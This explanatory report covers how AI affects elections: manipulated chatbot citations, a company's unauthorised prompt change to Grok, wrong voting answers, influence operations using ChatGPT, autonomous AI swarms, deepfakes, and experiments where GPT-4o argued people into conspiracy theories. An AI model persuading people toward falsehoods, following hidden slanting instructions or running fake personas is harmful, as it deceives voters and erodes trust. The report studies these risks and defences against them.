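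Opponents can change which sources a chatbot cites by getting voters to ask it a hostile question. When researchers in Gardner's study asked about attacks on Democratic candidates, reference sites such as Wikipedia fell from 18 to 4 percent of citations. Local news rose to 31 percent, and partisan outlets rose only to 8.3 percent.

Publishers that charge for their work or block AI companies from using it have less influence on the answers. Run for Something's team found that chatbots often left out outlets with paywalls and those suing AI companies, according to Stocktonia, a local news site in California. State broadcasters rarely have this problem because the government pays for their journalism. They can give it away, and AI companies can easily collect it for training and search.

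### The company's own instructions

The company that runs a chatbot can influence its answers by changing the system prompt for every user at once, so it doesn't need to plant anything on the web.

In May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up the unfounded claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI acknowledged that a change to the chatbot's response software had steered it towards the topic, and said the change was unauthorised. If so, someone was able to change the political answers of a widely used chatbot without the company's approval.

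Users noticed because the claim appeared where it made no sense. They would have had much more trouble detecting an instruction that applied only to questions about South Africa. The social media pilot by Velez and colleagues suggests that such a slant can change opinions. A suspicious reader also can't trace a system prompt's influence through citations, as they can with planted pages.

Companies can also distort answers without any partisan aim. In February 2024, Google suspended its Gemini chatbot's ability to create pictures of people after users publicised historically inaccurate and sometimes offensive images it had made. Google said the tool would sometimes "overcompensate" for diversity.

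A government with power over the company that makes a model can influence the model more directly than it can through the press. Waight and colleagues compared answers to questions about China from DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, with those from GPT-4o. DeepSeek's answer was more favourable to China for 99 percent of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. This could be due to Chinese regulation or to a larger share of Chinese text in DeepSeek's training data, and the comparison doesn't separate the two explanations. In the United States, the Trump administration has used executive orders and federal purchasing to push developers away from what it calls "woke" ideology, according to *AI in the 2026 Midterm Elections* (2025).

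### Wrong answers about voting

A chatbot can also affect an election without favouring anyone, by telling a voter the wrong deadline. *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (Institute for Strategic Dialogue, 2026) notes that election rules differ between states and often between counties, and can change from one election to the next. This makes them hard for chatbots to get right. A chatbot may rely on an outdated page as readily as a current one.

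Gardner's nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, commissioned its test of ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two Google search features to find out how often this happens. The researchers took their questions word for word from Google's autocomplete suggestions, so that they would resemble what voters ask. In a sample from October 2026, 13.9 percent of answers about how to vote included a fact that was wrong or out of date. In 5.9 percent of answers, the error could have made someone miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

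Errors depended more on the chatbot than on the question. Claude was wrong or out of date in a third of its answers about voting, Copilot in a quarter and ChatGPT in a tenth. Claude and Copilot together produced three-quarters of the clear errors across all subjects. The overall error rate is therefore a poor guide to the risk for a particular voter, who probably uses only one or two of these services.

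Error rates may also depend on how researchers access a chatbot. Run for Something Action's *CampSight* uses ordinary browser sessions because, the group says, models give meaningfully different answers through the interface that software developers use.

Other tests in 2026 also found frequent problems. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news, and nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained a factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). In Gardner's study, 5.1 percent of answers to all election questions had a clear factual error. These figures are hard to compare because the two tests took place months apart, with different questions and probably different standards for what counts as an error.

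A link to an official source would let voters check an answer. In tests by the States United Democracy Center, ChatGPT and Google's AI directed voters to their state's election website less than half the time, even after some improvement.

In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, the services in Gardner's study refused or otherwise failed to answer 32 percent of voting questions in Spanish, compared with 14 percent of the same questions in English. When a Spanish answer cited an official source, the link led to a page in Spanish only 15 percent of the time.

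## Fake media and fake accounts made with AI

People who run covert campaigns hide who is speaking, often behind invented journalists, voters or research institutes, whereas voters who get the wrong voting deadline from a chatbot know which company made the chatbot. Governments paid people to write under false names long before language models existed. Generative models, which produce text, images, voices and video on request, greatly reduce the labour this work takes.

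OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an operation that required each fake account to post 20 times a day. Someone who spends two minutes writing each post can produce 240 in an eight-hour day, enough for 12 accounts. If a model writes the posts and the person spends 20 seconds checking each one, the same day's work can supply 72 accounts. The model can also write in languages the person barely knows and answer people who reply.

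### How an operation works

OpenAI can see what its users ask ChatGPT to do, so its reports show how such campaigns work from day to day. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes people who probably worked at a private Chinese company with provincial governments as clients. They began by posing as immigrants, students, mothers and clerks living in the United States. One of their planning documents recommended giving Facebook accounts a believable daily life through posts about lifestyle and current affairs.

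They then asked ChatGPT for comments and comic strips that blamed data centres for higher electricity bills. Accounts on X posted these beside links to genuine news stories about power prices. The operators also requested code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms. They planned for the accounts to reply to one another so that the activity would look spontaneous. They also planned to test different topics, formats and audiences repeatedly to measure the response. They used ChatGPT to polish their work reports.

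Other operators invented an institution to give their claims authority. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) examined the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere, some under the wrong author's name. The operators used ChatGPT only to write the social media posts that promoted the site. Fortune (2026) reported that the institute rejected the accusation, but also found that one of the site's listed authors did not know it was using her name.

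Some people who work for influence operations may not know whom they are serving. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) describes a fake research centre through which Russian operatives hired people in Latin America. These employees apparently did original research in good faith, while the operatives used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that an Iranian operation invented seven journalists and placed almost 100 articles in small and medium-sized news outlets.

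### Whether AI-written propaganda persuades

*How Persuasive Is AI-Generated Propaganda?* (Goldstein, Chao and Grossman, 2024) found that articles written by GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, were nearly as persuasive as real propaganda. When people edited the instructions and selected the best output, the AI articles were on average at least as persuasive as the real propaganda.

A later study examined a working, Russian-backed propaganda site. Dolan (2025) reports in *Russian propaganda campaign used AI to scale output without sacrificing credibility* that AI tools significantly increased the site's output of articles without making them less credible or persuasive. The two studies suggest that propagandists can publish much more without losing quality. They provide little evidence about how many people will read the extra articles. Goldstein, quoted by Hanks, warned against assuming that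 a campaign works just because it uses AI.

### Output, audience and effect

OpenAI rates operations on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 (posts that stay on one platform) to 6. The table shows five operations from its 2026 reports.

| Operation | What the operators made with ChatGPT | Audience OpenAI found | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tech and Tariffs" (China) | Comments and cartoons attacking US technology policy | Little or no engagement with most posts | 1 |
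| International Burke Institute (Russia) | Posts promoting the institute | Few views; Telegram channels with 10,000–20,000 followers | Low 3 |
| "Fish Food" (Russia) | Posts for the pro-Russian Rybar network and other accounts | From 57 to over 150,000 views per post in one batch | High 3 |
| "No Bell" (Russia) | Posts and articles on African politics | One Facebook page with 3,000 followers; articles on African news sites | Low 4 |
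| "Trolling Stone" (several countries) | Articles and comments defending an alleged cult leader arrested in Argentina | Typically fewer than ten reactions per Facebook post; some articles on regional news sites | Low 4 |

The scale measures how far material spreads, not how many people read or believe it. "Trolling Stone" rates higher than "Fish Food" because news sites published some of its articles, although its Facebook posts attracted almost nobody. Many of its comments appeared under its own articles, so the operators had written both the articles and the apparent public reaction to them. OpenAI's reports don't measure whether any of these operations changed people's opinions.

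One batch of posts from "Fish Food" shows how much a tweet's audience depends on the account that posts it. The operator generated seven tweets with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on different X accounts. The most-viewed tweet came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, and the least-viewed from one with 827. The larger account had over 700 times as many followers, and its tweet received more than 2,600 times as many views. Differences in wording may have had some effect, but they can hardly explain so large a gap.

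Ben Nimmo, an investigator at OpenAI, had made the same point two years earlier. He told Michigan Public (2024) that AI helps campaigns produce more material and translate it, but does not solve their main problem, which is finding a credible way to put it in front of people.

A large view count can overstate how many people watched a video. In the weeks before the American midterm elections of November 2026, a Russian network posted deepfakes, realistic AI-made imitations of real people, in which celebrities such as Robert De Niro and Cher appeared to urge Americans not to vote for Democrats. Meduza's *For weeks, deepfake celebrities have been telling Americans not to vote* (2026) cites Bloomberg's finding that fake engagement inflated the view counts. Some clips reached 200,000 views in the first hour and then stopped gaining any, with almost no likes or reposts.

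View counts can miss some of an operation's effects. A ChatGPT user linked to Chinese law enforcement edited reports on what the user called "cyber special operations", which involved at least hundreds of staff and thousands of fake accounts. In a campaign against the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister, the YouTube videos OpenAI found had fewer than ten views each. But the user also described filing thousands of complaints against a Chinese dissident on X and spreading a fake obituary of another dissident. X did restrict the first dissident's account, though OpenAI could not confirm that the complaints were the cause. If they were, the operation silenced a critic without persuading anyone.

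OpenAI's reports may also be too reassuring, because a company can describe only the operations it detects. The Takaichi campaign went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help plan it. The user's reports mentioned Chinese models running on the operation's own computers, where no outside company could see the requests.

### Swarms and false consensus

Some researchers expect campaigns to become far more effective once AI runs the accounts as well as writing for them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) call such a system a malicious swarm in their essay *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, which *Science* published in 2026. A swarm consists of AI agents that keep lasting identities and memories and pursue shared goals while varying what they write. They adapt to people's reactions in real time, work across platforms and need little human supervision.

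On this view, fake accounts are dangerous mainly because they give the impression that many independent people agree. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 percent chance that a minister took a bribe, and that a commenter with independent knowledge is twice as likely to make the accusation if it is true as if it is false. Five such commenters should raise the reader's estimate to 89 percent. If all five repeat one such person's claim, the estimate should rise only to 33 percent. If one operator runs all five accounts and would post the accusation whether or not it was true, the estimate should stay at 20 percent. A reader who can't tell these cases apart may be badly misled even if no single comment is persuasive.

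False consensus can also affect people whose own opinions don't change. In the Chinese experiment on presumed influence, state media messages changed people's beliefs about others more than their own views, and in Kuran's model such beliefs help determine who speaks out. Schroeder and colleagues add that a swarm could drive journalists or dissidents out of public life with harassment that looks like spontaneous public anger.

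*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), a study of the risks in Africa, finds no clear evidence that fully autonomous swarms are running influence operations at scale. It distinguishes these swarms from AI-assisted writing and from networks of fake personas that people manage centrally. The operations OpenAI documented belong to these simpler kinds, since people gave the instructions and edited the reports.

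The main disagreement is about whether autonomous AI accounts would reach more people than earlier fake accounts did. Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American presidential campaign. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study which found that 1 percent of users saw 70 percent of the agency's content, and that it had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute this partly to the cost and slowness of human labour. Cheaper posts alone might have gone mostly to the same small group of users. But accounts that spent months in a local group, answering questions and making friends, might gradually gain an audience that a burst of posts could not. The Chinese operators who planned believable personas and repeated testing seem to have intended this, though their posts attracted little attention.

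### Deepfakes before an election

Two days before Slovakia's parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake recording appeared in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the pro-European party Progressive Slovakia, seemed to discuss electoral fraud with the journalist Monika Tódová. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) reported that tens of thousands of people heard it. IPI, a press freedom organisation, noted that the sound was poor and unconvincing, but subtitles supplied the words. Both Šimečka and Tódová immediately denied that the conversation had taken place. Slovak law restricted election coverage in the last days of the campaign, which made the recording harder to rebut. Šimečka then lost to Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine, and some newspapers asked whether a deepfake had swung the election.

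The main evidence for that idea was that Šimečka had led in the polls, including exit polls. De Nadal and Jančárik (2024), in *Beyond the deepfake hype*, point out that Fico's distrustful supporters were less willing to talk to pollsters. Exit polls also question people who have just voted, so they should have picked up any votes the recording had changed. The gap between the exit polls and the result is therefore evidence of polling error.

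The size of Fico's lead also makes it unlikely that the recording decided the election. His party finished about five percentage points, or nearly 150,000 votes, ahead of Šimečka's. To produce that lead by moving voters from Šimečka's party to Fico's, the recording would have had to convert almost 75,000 people. But its full audience is unknown because it also circulated on Telegram, and it may have persuaded some people to stay at home. To estimate its effect, researchers would need to compare similar voters who did and did not hear it.

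De Nadal and Jančárik think Slovaks were receptive to the recording. Only 18 percent trusted their government before the election, and more than half believed false stories about election manipulation. Prominent politicians also shared the recording as if it were genuine. These conditions can explain why people believed it, but they are also reasons many of the same people might have voted for Fico without it.

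In October 2025, shortly before Ireland's presidential election, a fake news report showed the candidate Catherine Connolly withdrawing from the race. She won easily. In October 2026, a Russian network spread videos with a baseless accusation against James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas. One post received more than 1.3 million views, according to Meduza. Talarico also won, according to *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026), a report for NPR. The fakes therefore did not decide either election, but they may have reduced the winners' margins.

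The effects of openly sponsored AI advertisements are also hard to determine. Campaigns spent $187 million promoting them in the 2026 midterms, more than 3,000 times as much as in 2024, and Republican-affiliated groups made 90 percent of the advertisements (Deck, 2026, *Political campaigns spent $187 million promoting AI-generated ads in the 2026 midterms*). Republicans lost heavily, as did Hungary's Fidesz after using AI videos in its campaign that year. These defeats don't show what effect the advertisements had, because a party that expects to lose may spend more on advertising.

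The results still count against forecasts that AI fakes would overwhelm elections. *Don't Panic (Yet)* (Simon and Altay, 2025) reached the same conclusion about 2024, when traditional sources of influence mattered more than generative AI. Vote counts would miss the broader aims of some foreign campaigns, however. *Russia, China and Iran Harness AI for US Midterm Disinformation* (Drozdiak, 2026) notes that these campaigns may try to change Americans' views on a subject such as aid to Ukraine rather than the result of a particular race.

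### The liar's dividend

A politician caught on a genuine recording can claim that it is fake. The legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron called the benefit of such a lie the "liar's dividend."

The benefit of denying a genuine recording grows as fakes become more common. Suppose innocent politicians always deny fake recordings, while guilty ones deny genuine recordings half the time. If 10 percent of recordings are fake, a voter who hears a denial should think there is an 18 percent chance that the recording is fake. If 40 percent are fake, that chance rises to 57 percent. If a politician stays silent, voters can conclude that the recording is genuine, because an innocent politician would have denied it.

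Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2023), in *The Liar's Dividend*, tested such denials in five survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, using written reports of real politicians' scandals. Falsely calling a story misinformation won a politician more support across party lines than staying silent or apologising. In a further test, a fact-check could eliminate the gain. The false denials did not reduce people's general trust in the media, which is some evidence against the fear that each denial damages confidence in all news.

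Denials largely failed when participants saw video of the scandal. Such denials may work better now, because convincing fake video has become much easier to make. Chatbots are not a reliable way to check whether material is fake. In the Brennan Center tests that Ahmed describes, run between February and August 2026, most chatbots could not identify AI-made images, audio or video, even when they had created the material.

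## What helps individuals resist manipulation

People who can't tell a fake recording from a real one by listening can still ask who published it and whether it makes sense. Psychologists disagree about how well people do this, and so about how much help they need.

### How gullible people are

In *Not Born Yesterday* (2020), the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues that people are much harder to fool than most of us think. On his account, listeners compare a claim with what they already know, weigh any reasons that come with it, and consider whether the speaker is well informed or has an interest in lying. He reasons that people who believed everything would be easy to exploit, so evolution should have favoured those who check. As evidence, Mercier cites the small effects of election campaigns and the uneven effects of Nazi propaganda.

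He also thinks that many people profess false beliefs without relying on them. In 2016, a conspiracy theory accused leading Democrats of holding children captive in a Washington pizzeria. One believer went there with a rifle, but others only gave the restaurant one-star reviews, and they would probably have done more if they had relied on the belief that children were captive there.

Experiments on news support part of this view. Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay (2025) pooled data from 67 papers, covering about 194,000 participants in 40 countries. Participants rated true news as far more accurate than false news and were more likely to doubt a true story than to believe a false one.

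Other experiments show how the checks can fail. In 2018, Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that people rated a false headline as slightly more accurate if they had already seen it once. Repetition didn't make people more likely to believe that the earth is a perfect square, so they do seem to check plausibility, but political lies are rarely that absurd. Trust in a source can also mislead people. In Shirikov's experiment, Putin's supporters believed false stories that carried a state outlet's logo.

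Group loyalty can also make manipulation harder to resist. Michael Barber and Jeremy Pope (2019) told some Americans that Donald Trump supported a liberal policy and others that he supported a conservative one. Many Republicans moved towards whichever position they were told was his. But loyalty does not stop people from responding to arguments. Ben Tappin and colleagues (2023) found that arguments persuaded partisans about as much when their party's leader took the opposite side as when they heard nothing about the leader's view.

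Someone can be hard to persuade and still be badly informed. Suppose state television convinced a woman years ago that foreign newspapers lie about her country. When one of them accurately reports that a minister stole public money, she compares the report with what she already believes, considers the source and rejects it. She has made all of Mercier's checks but reached the wrong answer, because she is checking new claims against old propaganda. Making her more sceptical would help only if she also came to doubt state television.

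### Prebunking and media literacy

Prebunking, also called inoculation, prepares people before they meet a false claim or a manipulative technique. It usually warns them that someone may try to mislead them, shows them a harmless example and explains the trick. Jon Roozenbeek and colleagues made five short videos for *Psychological inoculation improves resilience against misinformation on social media* (2022). Each video covers one technique, such as scapegoating or emotional language. The video on false choices uses a *Star Wars* scene in which a character treats anyone who is not with him as an enemy.

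In six online experiments with 6,464 people, participants watched either a prebunking video or an unrelated one and then judged social media posts. The prebunking videos made them better at recognising manipulation techniques and at telling manipulative posts from neutral ones. Two of the videos then ran as YouTube advertisements, and some viewers received a test question within a day. About 22,600 people answered, including a comparison group that had not seen the advertisements. The advertisements improved recognition by about 5 percent on average and cost roughly 5 cents per view.

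A later field test found a larger effect. In a 2025 study, Sander van der Linden and colleagues showed a 19-second video about emotional manipulation to about 376,000 Instagram users in Britain. Viewers were 21 percentage points more likely than a control group to spot manipulation in a headline, and the benefit was still there after five months. However, only 806 people answered the quiz behind this result, and people who answer quizzes may pay more attention to educational videos than other users do.

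The benefit usually seems to be shorter-lived. Rakoen Maertens and colleagues (2025) followed more than 11,000 people across five experiments and found that prebunking texts and videos could work for about a month, while the effects of games faded sooner. Reminders made the protection last longer, mainly by helping people remember the lesson. Campaigners can also prebunk a specific claim, as Hungary's opposition did in 2026, but they need to know which claim to expect.

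Media literacy training teaches people how to judge information in general. Andrew Guess and colleagues (2020) tested Facebook's tips for spotting false news, such as checking the source and looking at other reports. The tips widened the gap between how accurate people thought true and false headlines were by 26.5 percent in a representative American sample and by 17.5 percent in an online sample of highly educated Indians. Some of this gain remained after several weeks in the United States, but not in India. The tips had no effect in a largely rural part of northern India, where fewer people used social media.

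A longer course can help people whom a list of tips does not. In the Indian state of Bihar, Priyadarshi Amar and colleagues (2025) worked with a state agency to test a four-month course on health misinformation in an experiment with 13,500 students in 583 villages. Four months after the course ended, students who had been offered it were still better at telling true claims from false ones, including political claims it had not covered. Their parents improved too. The result suggests that time and personal teaching matter more than living in a city or using social media. But such courses need public money and access to schools, and a government that depends on propaganda has little reason to provide either.

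### Better judgement or more suspicion

Training can appear to work because it makes people more sceptical in general. Ariana Modirrousta-Galian and Philip Higham (2023) reanalysed experiments on prebunking games, in which players learn manipulative techniques by using them. They found that the games mostly made players more likely to call true and false headlines alike false. Emma Hoes and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. All three reduced belief in false claims but also made people more sceptical of true ones.

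In a hypothetical example, a reader sees 10 true and 10 false headlines and believes 7 of the true ones and 4 of the false ones. The table shows what happens if training makes her more suspicious of all headlines, or better at telling true headlines from false ones. The last column applies the same rates to a news feed with 90 true headlines and 10 false ones.

| Reader | True headlines believed (of 10) | False headlines believed (of 10) | Correct judgements (of 20) | Correct judgements in the feed (of 100) |
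|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7 | 4 | 13 | 69 |
| More suspicious | 5 | 2 | 13 | 53 |
| More discerning | 7 | 2 | 15 | 71 |

On a test that used only false headlines, the two kinds of training would look equally good, since both cut the number she believes from 4 to 2. With equal numbers of true and false headlines, training in suspicion doesn't change how many she judges correctly. In the more realistic feed it lowers that number, because most of the stories she now rejects are true.

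Alberto Acerbi, Altay and Mercier used similar reasoning in 2022 to argue that increasing trust in reliable news may do more good than fighting false news. In this feed, the reader would judge 4 more headlines correctly if she believed none of the false ones, and 4.5 more if she believed 75 percent of the true ones instead of 70 percent.

This argument depends on most news being reliable. If 90 of the 100 headlines were false, general suspicion would raise the reader's correct judgements from 61 to 77. Citizens of a country with heavily controlled media may therefore have good reason to be suspicious, though a person who believes nothing has no way to learn what the government has done.

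Supporters of prebunking reply that the better versions improve discernment. In 2025, Almog Simchon and colleagues, including van der Linden, pooled 33 prebunking experiments with about 37,000 people. On average, participants became better at telling reliable from unreliable news without becoming more inclined to reject news in general. Other researchers have improved the games by adding exercises that show players when they have wrongly rejected a true story. The critics' objection therefore applies to some training more than to prebunking as a whole, but counting only the falsehoods people reject cannot show whether a programme avoids the problem.

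### Labels that name the machine

Some governments now require labels on AI-made material. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, tested whether such labels make political arguments less persuasive. They showed 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about public policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, some were told that a human policy expert had, and some saw no label. The messages moved opinions by an average of 9.7 points. Nearly 95 percent of people who saw a label believed it. But the labels did not measurably change how far opinions moved, how accurate people thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

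Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi (2024) found that labeling a news headline AI-generated made people in the United States and Britain think it less accurate, even when it was true or a person had written it. The effect was about a third as large as that of labeling the headline false. Readers can evaluate the reasons in an argument whoever wrote it, but with a headline they have little to rely on except the source. Labeling headlines may therefore make readers more suspicious in general without helping them tell true from false.

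Text may deserve more of this attention than it gets. According to Tech Policy Press' *A Policy Playbook to Inoculate the Public Against AI Text Falsehoods*, the International Panel on the Information Environment, a research consortium, reviewed 24 randomised trials and concluded that the most immediate persuasive risk from generative AI comes from text rather than fake images and video. Readers can learn from a label that a machine wrote a text, but not whether someone instructed it to leave out half the evidence.

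### Warnings about a chatbot's aims

Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, tested a one-paragraph warning that language models can sound confident while being wrong, that people can instruct them to persuade or manipulate, and that they may present only one side. Participants then talked with a model that tried to change their minds. In the first experiment, 1,992 Americans discussed housing policy with GPT-4.1. In the second, 1,216 discussed one of 15 political questions with Grok 4.5.

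Across the two experiments, the warning cut the change in people's views by 48 percent (95 percent confidence interval, 37 to 60 percent). The reduction was 1.8 points in the first experiment and about 3.2 points in the second. Telling people which side the model would argue gave no detectable extra protection.

The warning could have reduced persuasion by more than 48 percent. The models argued against anyone with a clear opinion, and people who give extreme answers tend to give milder ones when asked again, even if nobody has persuaded them, which would look like persuasion in both groups. For example, if opinions moved 8 points without the warning and 4 with it, but 2 points of each change would have happened anyway, then the warning cut persuasion from 6 points to 2, or by two-thirds.

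Trust in generative AI did not fall measurably, which suggests that the warning did more than make people dislike chatbots. But Orchinik and Rand measured opinions immediately after the conversation, so the experiments don't show whether a warning would still help two months later, or whether warned people would also resist a chatbot that was right.

For *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who held at least one economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as the idea that every job an immigrant takes is one fewer for a citizen. Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT's training data favoured the other party. The strongest version of the warning added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with a politician from that party. Altman has given money to both sides, so the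 researchers could give Democrats and Republicans opposite warnings without inventing anything. ChatGPT, instructed to be truthful, then tried to talk participants out of their belief.

The strong warning reduced persuasion by 28 percent. Of the people who read it, 22 percent completely gave up the mistaken belief, compared with 34 percent of those who did not. Warned participants stayed engaged and wrote and argued more, much as a partisan might with someone from the other side. Unlike Orchinik and Rand's warning, this one slightly reduced general trust in chatbots.

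A more even-handed notice that AI systems can be biased despite efforts to make them balanced had no measurable effect. It may have been too reassuring. Orchinik and Rand's paragraph was also general, but it said someone might have told the model to manipulate the reader. People seem to become more careful when they suspect someone is trying to manipulate them than when they hear that a tool is imperfect.

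A politician can exploit this reaction by telling supporters that a chatbot belongs to the other side, which can make them less willing to accept accurate corrections from it. The best protection would help people resist a chatbot with a hidden aim without making them distrust a truthful one, but neither of these experiments compared the two kinds of chatbot.

### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

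Chatbots can also help people give up false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 Americans described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo then responded to that evidence over three rounds of conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. According to the Science Media Centre, 99 percent of a checked sample of the AI's claims were true.

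Many psychologists had thought that conspiracy theories served emotional or social needs and that evidence would do little to weaken belief in them. People who changed their minds after talking with a machine might have done so because they thought it was neutral, or because it was patient and polite. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested such explanations in two experiments with 2,193 Americans, changing one feature of the conversation at a time.

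| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points, 0–100 scale) |
|---|---|
| **First experiment** | |
| Standard conversation | 10.9 |
| AI instructed to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told not to use facts or reasoning | 3.8 |
| **Second experiment** | |
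| Standard conversation | 14.6 |
| One tailored message, no conversation | 11.8 |
| Conversation about something else | 1.4 |

Only removing facts and reasoning clearly weakened the effect. Each comparison in the first experiment could reliably detect only a difference of about 6 or 7 points, so it may have missed smaller ones. The estimate for people who knew the AI's aim does not entirely rule out a reduction as large as Orchinik and Rand's. In another experiment, described in *Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, the method also worked when participants thought they were talking to a human expert. A well-informed person could probably do much the same, but few people know enough to answer whatever theory a stranger brings up.

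These results support Mercier's view that people respond to good reasons, and weaken the idea that group loyalty makes such beliefs immune to evidence. Even among people whose friends and family mostly shared the theory, the conversation reduced belief by about 7 points more than a conversation about something else. People who distrusted AI changed their beliefs less than others, but still substantially. However, most people did not abandon their theory. In the second experiment, 23 percent of those who had thought it more likely true than false ended up thinking it more likely false.

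The method also works on political and prejudiced beliefs. *Dialogues on Democracy* (Hopkins, Costello and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 1,802 Republicans who thought fraud had affected the 2020 presidential election. The conversations reduced belief more than a plain statement that the claim was wrong. Belief fell most among the most convinced participants, though they also had the most room for a reduction. Adapting the argument to a person's values worked no better than adapting it to their evidence. Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that conversations with Claude 3.5 Sonnet substantially reduced belief in antisemitic conspiracy theories among 1,224 Americans who held them.

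A chatbot has less evidence to offer in the first days after an event, when rumours spread quickly. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026) studied conspiracy theories at this stage in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*. Uko (2026) reports in *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* that the chatbots could counter these theories before they became entrenched.

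Someone who thinks AI companies belong to the conspiracy is unlikely to start such a conversation. The *Just the Facts* experiments also excluded people who used a phone, including 483 in the second experiment. Wardle (2026) criticises this field for treating persuasion as a short-term change of attitude in a randomised trial. The two-month follow-up partly addresses this criticism, but it does not show whether people stopped spreading the theory or left the groups where they learned it.

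### The same method in reverse

A chatbot can argue for a falsehood as readily as against one, so it matters whether people's beliefs become more accurate, not only whether they change. The AI Trials Observatory, a continually updated review that Velez and colleagues cite, collects randomised trials of how generative AI affects belief accuracy.

*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans on how well language models argue people into and out of conspiracy theories. Each participant chose a theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned a model to argue for or against it. Fact-checking classed 91 percent of the theories as false. In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against a theory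 and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for one. The ordinary version of GPT-4o promoted the theories just as readily and almost as effectively.

Participants did not seem to notice that the model was misleading them. They rated its arguments for a theory as stronger and more informative than those against it, and no more biased. This is hard to reconcile with a strong version of Mercier's view. People may be good at checking a claim against what they know, but the participants were undecided on these subjects.

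The truth still had some advantages. Arguing against a conspiracy theory moved 16 percent of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for one moved only 7 percent that far. Arguing against a theory also greatly improved the mock social media posts that participants wrote afterwards. Arguing for one had little effect on the posts, possibly because people who have begun to doubt the moon landing, for example, aren't ready to say so in public.

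GPT-4o was much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories when instructed to use only accurate arguments. It raised belief by 4.6 points when it argued for a theory, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when it argued against one. In its arguments for the theories, 5.9 percent of claims were clearly false, compared with 22.8 percent in the previous experiment. The remaining increase in belief probably came partly from true facts chosen to mislead. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories. These safeguards protect people only if whoever runs the chatbot keeps them in place.

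Correction also worked. After the first experiment, the researchers told participants that the AI had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, to below its starting level. Outside an experiment, whoever set up a misleading chatbot has no reason to tell users that it misled them, so many would never learn that they needed a correction.

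## How Hungary's government lost the 2026 election despite its media dominance

On 12 April 2026, Hungarians voted out Prime Minister Viktor Orbán and his party, Fidesz, which had won the previous four elections. Over 16 years in power, his government had gained control of most of the country's news. The research institute Political Capital describes his system as an informational autocracy, which keeps power mainly by appearing competent. The election is the clearest recent test of whether voters can reject a government that dominates the media.

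### How Fidesz built its media system

To dominate the media, Fidesz relied more on money and friendly owners than on censorship. In 2016, *Népszabadság*, once Hungary's best-selling daily broadsheet, closed overnight. Its former deputy editor wrote in the Taipei Times (2026) that Orbán's childhood friend Lőrinc Mészáros now effectively controls the entire printed press. In 2018, pro-government owners put several hundred newspapers, broadcasters and websites into one foundation, KESMA. In 2020, nearly all the staff of Index, the largest online news site, resigned after its editor lost his job under political pressure.

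State advertising kept friendly outlets in business. A study by the watchdog Mérték Media Monitor found that up to 90 percent of state advertising revenue went to pro-Fidesz media (cited in Fortune, 2024). The outlets seem to have given favorable coverage in return. *Media Capture through Favor Exchange* (Szeidl and Szucs, 2016) found that a newspaper with ties to the political right covered corruption less than an opposition newspaper did, but only until those ties publicly broke down.

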